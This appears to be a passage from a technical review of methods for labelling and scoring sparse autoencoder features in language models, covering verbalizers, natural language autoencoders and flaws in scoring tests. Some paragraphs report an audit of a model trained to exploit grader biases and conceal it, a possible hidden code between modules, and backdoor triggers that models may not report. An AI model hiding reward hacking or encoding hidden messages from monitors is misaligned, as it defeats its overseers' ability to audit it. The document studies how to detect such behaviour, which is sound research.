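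Either the smaller models' features are harder to read, or the adapter loses information. The 4B result suggests that the adapter loses some, since a reader almost seven times as large should otherwise do at least as well. The adapter learns to match whole activations on ordinary text, and a direction that rarely appears in that text contributes little to the error that training reduces. The adapter may therefore badly distort rare features. Fine-tuning the 27B verbalizer on some labelled features from the 1B model would help distinguish the two explanations. If agreement stayed near 18%, the adapter would probably not be the cause.

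Li and colleagues' 70B model did receive that sort of training, and it read the 8B model's features about as well as the 8B model did. A much larger explainer did not clearly beat the subject model at reading the subject's own features in either study. That suits a laboratory studying its most capable model, because it has no larger model to use. Neither study tested a much smaller explainer on a large subject, which would take less compute.

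Meng and colleagues trained each verbalizer only once, so small differences in their tables deserve little weight. For example, doubling the training set lowered agreement from 19.6% to 17.6% a quarter of the way through the 1B model's layers.

### What a verbalizer saves

In the earlier estimates, a text-based explainer read about 1,680 tokens of instructions and examples and wrote a 30-token label. Meng and colleagues use a prompt of roughly 50 tokens and labels of at most 15, so their verbalizer processes about 26 times fewer tokens. Even a 405-billion-parameter verbalizer would therefore need less than a quarter of the computation per label that Llama 3.1 70B needs when it reads examples.

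The verbalizer can also label a feature without first searching a corpus for activating examples. This matters most for very rare features, for which the search was by far the largest part of the work. The 27B verbalizer can also read a second dictionary for the same layer, as the comparison of dictionary widths showed, so a new dictionary does not need a new explainer. Li and colleagues used one explainer for 31 layers. When they left the layer number out of the prompt, 77% of the tokens in its labels stayed the same.

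A verbalizer saves much less if the laboratory also wants to check the labels. Detection and fuzzing both need passages that activate the feature, so the laboratory still has to search for examples. With an open model as explainer and scorer, writing labels was less than 5% of the combined cost of writing and scoring, so a verbalizer that wrote them at no cost would save less than 5% of that total.

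A new subject model also needs its own training labels, which come from text. If a text-based explainer labels our example feature "stop", the verbalizer learns to write "stop". Meng and colleagues' filter removes many bad labels, but its judge receives only passages on which the feature is active. Because "stop" fits all of them, the filter can reject the label only if the judge rates it as too general.

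Some errors do cancel out. In Li and colleagues' results, the 8B model's labels had a simulation score of 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the reference labels it had learned from. The researchers also read 100 of the model's labels that had received the lowest possible similarity rating. They blamed the reference label in about 44 cases, the judge in 11, and the extreme rarity of the feature in 18, which leaves 27 mistakes by the explainer. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia's label described technical terms for computation, while the trained model's label correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

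A student can improve on its teacher in this way when the teacher's errors are random, because the student can't predict them from the vector. But if text-based labels systematically leave out the second half of a condition, the verbalizer will learn to leave it out too, and its labels will agree well with the references.

Output features are a likely example. Their decoder directions should carry information about what the features do, but the training labels describe the text that activates them. Meng and colleagues train their verbalizer on labels based on observed behaviour, even though they present verbalizers as a way to move beyond such labels.

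The verbalizer seems to read more from the vector than those labels contain. For a feature whose strongest token was always "forever", Neuronpedia gave the label "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer wrote "forever". When the researchers inserted two directions at once, one for love and enthusiasm and one for coffee, the verbalizer wrote "love of coffee". These are selected examples, and the better label in the first would not have scored higher on the main test, because the judge accepts labels that are broader or narrower than the reference.

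### Learning from real activations

An explainer can get past its teacher's errors if it trains on the subject model's behaviour. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, begin with Neuronpedia's labels in the usual way and then add a second stage:

1. The explainer writes several candidate labels for a new feature.
2. Another language model writes texts to fit each candidate.
3. The subject model processes the texts, and each candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of them.
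4. Training makes the explainer more likely to write the best candidate than a plausible one that scored clearly lower.

The improved explainer then writes new candidates, and the researchers repeat the process once. They compared its labels with text-based labels from Neuronpedia, some of which were written by newer frontier models. The table gives the results of a form of generation scoring, which measures the share of texts written to fit a label that activated the feature. Results are averaged over the two layers tested in each model.

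| Source of the labels | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, from text | 24.4% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5, from text | 44.1% | 50.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, from text | 44.7% | 52.7% | 31.6% |
| SAEExplainer, from the direction | 50.3% | 55.4% | 40.1% |

These results also cover newer text-based explainers than the earlier comparisons, which used no frontier model newer than 2024. On the two smaller subjects, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-4o mini by about 20 points, a far larger gain than detection and fuzzing showed between mid-sized and strong explainers. This supports the suspicion that detection and fuzzing miss improvements, since they barely penalize broad labels, unlike generation scoring.

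On Gemma 2 27B, however, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o mini, and Claude's lead was under five points. The 27B model might have features that are harder to describe from text. Its dictionary is also larger, with 131,000 features compared with 16,000 for the 9B model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the dictionary.

He and colleagues used the chat version of each subject as its explainer, so models with 8 or 9 billion parameters outscored GPT-5 here. Part of that lead comes from training on almost the same task as the test. The advantage is less consistent on a separate input score, which measures how well a label captures the text that activates the feature. SAEExplainer averaged 80.8 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 81.7 for GPT-5, but was ahead on Llama 3.1 8B (72.8 to 70.3) and Gemma 2 27B (66.8 to 59.7).

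The second stage also favours labels that are too narrow. GPT-5 labelled one Llama feature "third-person singular present-tense verbs" ending in "-s", but a text written to fit that label did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label was about film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text written to fit it activated the feature four times as strongly as any example stored on Neuronpedia. This shows that "Hates" in a film title activates the feature, but the feature might also respond to something else, and a reward based on the single highest activation would be no higher if the label mentioned it.

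Late features may be less of a problem for verbalizers than the Gemma 3 table implies. Agreement falls with depth in that table, and Meng and colleagues suggest this may be because they insert each vector at the feature's own layer. A verbalizer for layer 53 of the 27B model then has only eight layers left to turn the vector into words. SAEExplainer always inserts the vector after the second layer. On Gemma 2 9B, its input score dipped for features halfway through the model but stayed above 80 for those at 70% and 90% of the depth.

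### Natural language autoencoders

A verbalizer for features can describe only what the SAE has put in its dictionary. Researchers at Anthropic have tried doing without the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a system to describe a whole activation vector in a few short paragraphs. It has two modules, both of which begin as copies of the subject model:

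- The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z.
- The reconstructor receives only the description and computes a vector ĥ. It keeps the subject's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear map.

Training makes the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original, and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

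Here h̄ is the average activation, so the fraction is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average and 1 if it reproduces each activation perfectly. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, because if a description leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't restore it and the error rises.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of words, which training can't adjust smoothly. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

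Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both modules on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. After this training, the modules explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to between 0.6 and 0.8. A value of 0.7 leaves an error of 0.3, which is what Gao and colleagues' formula gives for a GPT-4 dictionary of 16.8 million features with 32 active per token. The models and layers differ, so this comparison is rough.

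The summaries also depend on text-based labels, but less strongly. The researchers asked for summaries of what a model would be "thinking about" at that point, which they acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

#### Results by model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each two thirds of the way through the model. They tested whether the descriptions included information that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the context implies it. Scores improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. Opus 4.6's score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

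Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three models, had the lowest fraction of variance explained throughout training but the best results on four of the five tests. Its activations may be harder to describe completely, but the descriptions may still be at least as useful. But the researchers chose each training budget for convenience and warn against treating the three models as a controlled comparison of sizes.

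In one audit, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious cue in the question. This led the researchers to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found such examples in the data.

They also compared autoencoders with SAEs on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the model that grades its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent given the autoencoder's descriptions could find this motive without seeing the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. The SAE's dictionary had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of biases in a grading model. The SAE was trained on general text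 that lacked this idea, whereas the autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, which already contained it.

#### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. False statements were about as common at the end of training as at the start. Broad claims about a text's subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text.

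The researchers found two signs that a claim is reliable. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The second sign is too noisy to settle individual cases. Both signs come from claims about the input, which anyone can check. Auditors most want to know about claims that describe what the model is planning or suspects, but these can't be checked in the same way.

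Another risk is that the two modules develop a private code, in which normal-looking words carry hidden information. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

#### What the dictionary provided

Without a dictionary, the computation needed for labelling depends on the amount of text rather than the number of features. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer texts. Describing six such transcripts produces as much text as a million 30-token labels, which a laboratory writes only once. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the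 reinforcement learning alone took 16 H100 processors a day and a half.

Researchers can also search a dictionary's fixed list of features for topics such as deception, then use little compute to monitor the features they find as the model runs. An autoencoder describes only the activations that someone chooses to give it, and its verbalizer might be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a planted backdoor, whose trigger a model may fail to report even when other methods can detect it.

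Without the list, the usual scores no longer apply, because a description of one activation gives a scorer no predictions to test on other passages. Readers also cannot tell which part of the activation led to a particular claim, or whether the verbalizer inferred something that the activation did not contain.

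## Whether a high score shows that a label is true

A label can have a high balanced accuracy even when most of the passages it fits do not activate the feature. Suppose a label fits 90% of the passages that activate a feature and 5% of those that do not. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.90 + 0.95), or 0.925, well above the medians that Paulo and colleagues report. If the feature is active in one passage in 10,000, a million passages include 100 active ones. The label fits 90 of these and 49,995 of the other 999,900. Of the 50,085 passages that fit the label, only 0.2% activate the feature.

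This matters most when a researcher starts from the label and uses the feature to detect passages that fit it. If the label is "deceptive statements", the feature fails to activate on 99.8% of the passages that fit that label. It matters less to a researcher who sees the feature activate and then reads its label, because the label fits the passage nine times out of ten.

Testing the label on more inactive passages is an expensive way to rule this out. The label must wrongly fit no more than about one inactive passage in 11,000 if even half of the passages it fits are to activate the feature. A test with no errors on n passages shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 3/n, so the laboratory would need about 33,000 inactive passages per feature. At the earlier prices for Llama 3.1 70B, that costs about $2 per label, compared with less than a cent for a test on 100 passages.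 If the scorer misjudges one passage in 1,000, no number of passages will be enough.

Starting from the label takes much less work. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence, and then checked whether the neuron was active on it. In the example above, nearly all 20 sentences would fail to activate the feature, which is enough to reject the label as a description of when the feature is active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, to find what the label missed. Even labels with high simulation scores often failed this test. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday and active on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

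Huang and colleagues also work out how a false label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". With only five random texts in the scoring set, the mistake shows only if one of them contains "2001". If a share q of all texts contain it, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

With q at 0.1%, the set fails to show that the label is wrong 99.5% of the time. Sentences written to fit the label show this at once, because about half of them will mention 2001. But they don't measure the label's precision on ordinary text, because the model that writes them determines how often each case appears.

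### Labels that fit several features

A label can also be true of many features at once. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels between them, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features.

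Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits of information. Once a reader knows the label, the remaining uncertainty is on average

Σ (nₐ / 722) × log₂ nₐ

where nₐ is the number of features with label a, and the sum runs over all the labels. The result is 2.85 bits, which is like having to guess among seven equally likely features.

The 82.1% is probably an overestimate for a whole dictionary. The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, and they cover 45% of the features, so this collection is unusually repetitive. Many features with the same label are also in different layers, and some of them may represent one concept that persists through the model. McCann accepts that such repetition can be harmless. The ten features labelled "she" are harder to excuse because they all come from a single layer and component.

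McCann expects labels written by models to collide at least as often as labels written by people, but has not tested this. Exact matches may well be rarer, because models can phrase the same idea in many ways, but two differently worded labels may be just as hard to tell apart. The people who wrote the labels had some of the lost information. Their notes on the "plural nouns" features mention "algebra contexts" for one and "multiple languages" for another, but the short label omits these details.

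Detection scores can't reveal the problem, because the scorer never has to compare one feature with another. McCann proposes a discrimination score that forces the comparison:

discrimination score = average over neighbours g of P( J(t⁺) > J(t⁻) )

Here J(t) is the scorer's estimate, given the label, of how likely the feature is to be active on text t. The text t⁺ activates the feature but not its neighbour g, and t⁻ activates g but not the feature. Suppose our example feature, active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", has a neighbour that is active on "stop" in "bus stop". Given only the label "stop", the scorer gives both texts similar estimates, so the score is about 0.5. If the label also includes the condition that "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", the score is close to 1.

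Nobody has reported results for this score. McCann estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, it would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. McCann seems to count a detection score as a single call to the scorer. But 32 pairs contain 64 passages, and one of the detection tests by Paulo and colleagues used 100, so the two scores could take about the same amount of compute. McCann also suggests a correction that takes less compute, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. An explainer could easily defeat this by adding a meaningless word to make each label unique.

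Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use a related method to address broad labels. They test each label on sentences that closely resemble the active ones but do not activate the feature, and report that such sentences are more effective at proving labels wrong. For the label "stop", these would include sentences about bus stops. This test detects labels that cover too much text, while the discrimination score measures whether a label distinguishes a feature from its neighbours.

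When a label fails to separate two features, the cause may be the dictionary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary. For example, each might be active on its own random selection of mathematical terms. Either feature looks sensible by itself, but no label could explain the difference between them. With the paper's software, a researcher therefore compares similar features side by side before judging any labels. The software then extends the researcher's judgments to the rest of the dictionary. Three experts tried it on 16,384 features.

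Kim and colleagues treat agreement among three explainers as a sign that a label is reliable. They acknowledge that the explainers may share biases, and add three kinds of score as a further check. Both safeguards could fail on our example, because three explainers given the same passages might all write "stop", and standard scores barely penalize that label.

### When a feature is active and what it does

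A label may predict exactly when a feature is active and still be a poor guide to what the feature does. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL. They recorded a neuron's activation while the model processed "The year after 2000 is", then inserted that value while it processed "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, which together cover 27% of GPT-4's labels. For each concept, they replaced the activations of many neurons together, choosing the neurons at random, by GPT-4's labels and their scores, or by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test inputs. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label changed the answer as predicted about as often as random ones. On numbers, the neurons chosen by label did better than random ones, but still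 far worse than those chosen by their activations.

Neurons may be the wrong unit to label, but that would explain only part of the labels' failure. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron had the predicted effect, and they suggest that concepts are spread across many neurons. But on the same model, choosing neurons by their activations worked much better than choosing them by their labels. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best followed the concept accounted for 80% of the effect.

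SAE features look more promising. As described earlier, Liu and Deng used the model's weights to correctly predict one effect of certain features. But they did not use labels based on example texts to make those predictions, which cover only a minority of the features in the Gemma 2 dictionaries.

A feature's activity is an especially poor guide to its meaning when the label is abstract. Researchers often look for a reasoning feature by finding one that is more active on texts with reasoning than on other texts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* that such a feature may respond only to cues that accompany reasoning, perhaps the word "therefore". They propose inserting suspect tokens into other text to see whether the feature activates, and having a language model look for counterexamples. A feature labelled "deception"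 needs the same tests, since it might respond to words common in stories about liars.

### High scores from random models

Even a true label can mislead researchers about what they have found. As reported earlier, SAEs trained on transformers with random weights often get scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. A random transformer has learned nothing, but it still gives every token its own vector, and an SAE may find directions that separate tokens. A label such as "the word 'river'" would then be accurate and deserve its high score, but researchers would be wrong to conclude that the SAE had found something the model computes.

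At first sight, this conflicts with the low fuzzing scores that Paulo and colleagues got for a random SAE. But the experiments make different things random:

| Experiment | Random part | Trained part | Score, compared with normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* | Subject model | SAE | Similar in many settings |
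| Paulo and colleagues | SAE | Subject model | 0.55, compared with 0.76 |

The second experiment uses arbitrary feature directions, so each feature tends to be active on unrelated texts. The low score shows that fuzzing can detect features without a pattern. It can't distinguish a pattern the model learned from one that comes simply from the tokens in the text.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs with some parts frozen at random values and the rest trained. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The trained parts can evidently make up for most of what the random parts lack, at least on this measure. An average score of 0.90 therefore does not show that training found the right features.

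*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* recommends comparing every dictionary with a random baseline and measuring how abstract its features are. A simple way to do the second would be to report features separately if a list of tokens describes them completely, since a random model may well have such features too. This matters more when researchers compare models of different sizes, because easy token features could keep the average score steady while the more abstract features become harder to label.

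### High scores without the label

All these objections assume that a score at least measures how well the label fits the test passages. In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Chen shows that one can score well on some test sets without using the label.

Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests on features of GPT-2 small. Chen sampled 500 of these features at random, which had 1,001 test runs between them. A typical run has 20 active passages and five inactive ones. Neuronpedia cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which is on the middle token 91.3% of the time. The marks on active passages therefore nearly always include the middle token. The marks on inactive passages almost never do, because the software restarts its random number generator for each passage and so keeps marking the same positions.

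These are the balanced accuracies for three ways of judging the same passages:

| Method | Uses the label | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Yes | 0.838 |
| Accept if the middle token is marked | No | 0.979 |
| Accept or reject by the number of marks | No | 0.969 |

Counting works because inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked, so Chen had to infer which version of the software it had used and reconstruct the marks from that. If the marks on inactive passages were in random positions instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and score higher than the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The counting rule's result is the safer of the two because it does not depend on those positions.

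Other software has similar faults. EleutherAI's labelling library, Delphi, marks the same position in every inactive passage but in only 4.3% of active ones. Rejecting every passage marked at that position scores 0.978. Chen also found that 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature had already been shown to the explainer, which could favour labels that fit only the examples it was given.

A formula gives the highest balanced accuracy that any rule based only on the marks can reach:

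highest balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + D)

D is the largest difference between how often any set of mark patterns occurs in active passages and how often it occurs in inactive ones. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, D is zero and no rule that uses only the marks can beat guessing. Chen suggests giving each inactive passage the marks from a randomly chosen active one, but has not built a test set this way.

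#### Whether scorers use these shortcuts

Language models do not necessarily use an available shortcut. The middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on 16 of the stored items. On those items, each of the three language models that Chen checked rejected all five inactive passages and accepted nine or ten of the 11 active ones, so they mostly ignored the cue. Sixteen items are too few to establish whether the models use shortcuts, and there was some sign that they did better on features for which counting marks works well.

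The results of Paulo and colleagues also suggest that language models rely mainly on the label. Random labels scored 0.51 on fuzzing in their experiments, whereas a scorer that followed the marks would have scored well with any label.

Chen next tested whether the position of the peak changes which features score highest. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. On 49 features, Jev's simulation scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on passages cut at random points from web text. Their rank correlation with the scores from always predicting the middle token was 0.51. By a criterion fixed in advance, the test showed that the position of the peak affected the scores, but not that it reordered the features. In simulated data, the test detected reordering reliably only when the position cue made up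 at least 70% of the score, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

The passages cut at random points provide the best evidence that scorers can use labels. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Always predicting the same position scored at most 0.015. Jev scored higher on the stored passages, at 0.478. The position cue may not explain the whole difference, because those passages also differed in length and in the share of inactive text.

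Scorers trained on such data are more likely to learn the shortcuts. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages of 360 features and tested it on 100 others. It scored 0.526 when trained with labels and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them. The version with labels fell to 0.193 on the passages cut at random points. Choi and colleagues trained their cheap scorer on other data, so it may not have this fault, but anyone who wants to save money with a trained scorer should first test it with shuffled labels.

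### What a stronger scorer would fix

A stronger scorer makes fewer mistakes when it applies a label. In the example at the start of this section, the 5% of inactive passages that seem to fit the label might all be the scorer's errors, and a better scorer would then reveal that the label is accurate. Most of the other faults lie in the test:

| Fault | Effect of a stronger scorer | What would help |
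|---|---|---|
| The scorer misapplies a clear label | Reduces it | A stronger scorer |
| The label is ambiguous | Small | Stricter wording |
| Inactive passages include no near misses | None | Sentences written to fit the label |
| The label also fits neighbouring features | None | Passages that activate the neighbours |
| The marks reveal the answer | None, or harmful | Matched marks and shuffled labels |
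| Scores change with each draw of passages | None | More passages |
| The feature's effect is unknown | None | Changing the feature and observing the output |
| The feature reflects only the tokens in the text | None | A subject model with random weights |

A stronger scorer could make the problem with the marks worse, because it might be better at spotting patterns in the test. It also can't tell which meaning of an ambiguous label is intended. Huang and colleagues note that more than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's release contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean Italian food in general or only the ingredients of a pizza.

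Human experts' labels aren't an independent standard if they are graded with the same scores. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools wrote labels that scored lower than those from Delphi or from an agent. The experts may have written worse labels, or they may have included details that the scorer couldn't use. Telling which would require testing the experts' labels and the automated ones on near misses.

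More capable models could still help a great deal with checking labels by writing near misses, as some explainers already do to test their own labels. Researchers can then run the subject model on these texts and measure whether the feature is active, so no scorer is needed to judge the result. The third premise is therefore more plausible if researchers change the test than if they only upgrade the scorer.

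### A checking procedure

The evidence supports testing the scoring method first, then the whole dictionary, and then each label that someone plans to rely on.

1. Score about 1,000 features with their real labels and again with the labels shuffled. Apply simple rules that use only the marks or positions. Real labels should do clearly better than both.
2. Take some labels that are known to be right, make them too broad or too narrow, and confirm that the score falls, as in the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.
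3. Label and score a dictionary for a copy of the subject model with random weights, to see how much of the average score depends on learning.
4. Estimate the average quality of the labels from a random sample of features, using passages that the explainer has not seen.
5. For each important label, measure recall on passages that activate the feature at all strengths. Measure precision on sentences written to fit the label, including unusual cases.
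6. Compare the feature with its nearest neighbours, using texts that activate only one of them.
7. If the label will guide a change to the model, change the feature and check that the output changes as expected.

The fourth step should use several draws of passages. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores of individual features change a lot between draws, so a high score on one small test is a poor reason to skip the later steps.

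The fifth step is affordable for whole dictionaries. At the earlier prices, having Llama 3.1 70B write 40 sentences of 32 tokens for each of a million features would cost about $570. Running them through the subject model would cost about $110 for Gemma 2 9B and $5,200 for a model with 405 billion parameters. Measuring recall with a detection test on 50 active passages per feature would add about $2,900. The total is roughly $3,600 for the smaller model and $8,700 for the larger one, compared with $12,600 for the standard detection and fuzzing tests. Replacing random inactive passages with written ones would therefore give a much better test of precision for less money.

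This estimate leaves out features that depend on long contexts, which would require much longer written texts. It also assumes that the sentences fit the label. Huang and colleagues checked their sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid, with most of the mistakes on labels about spelling.

#### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

If the written sentences don't activate the feature, the label may be too broad, or the feature may be erratic. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) offers a way to tell which. A language model writes new texts that resemble the feature's activating examples, without anyone first describing the feature, and the researchers measure how often the feature is active on them. If it is often inactive even on close imitations, a better label may not exist. If it is reliably active, the label is more likely to be the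 problem and is worth rewriting.

Kim and colleagues explain that *FADE* uses its four measures to separate poor descriptions from defects in the features themselves. McCann cites work by Paulo and Belrose that evaluates features without written explanations. This removes the effects of the explainer and its prompt, but it shows only whether a feature has a consistent pattern, so a laboratory that wants to search its dictionary by topic still has to check the labels.

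#### Testing many features at once

Testing every feature in a large dictionary for effects can produce many false positives. If a test wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time, about 500 of 10,000 features with no effect will pass. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) proposes a method that accounts for this. It compares runs of the subject model with and without the feature and combines the results in an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the feature has no effect. Researchers can stop collecting runs at any time without making false positives more likely.

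To keep the expected share of false discoveries below α among n features, the method accepts the k features with the highest e-values, for the largest k at which each of them satisfies

e ≥ n / (αk)

With 10,000 features and α at 5%, accepting 100 of them requires an e-value of at least 2,000 for each. With a billion features, accepting 100 requires at least 200 million for each. The e-value for a real effect tends to grow by multiplication as evidence accumulates. If each pair of runs multiplies it by the same factor, reaching 200 million takes only about two and a half times as many pairs per feature as reaching 2,000. A laboratory that has not narrowed down its candidates faces a larger increase in work from having to test a billion features instead of 10,000.
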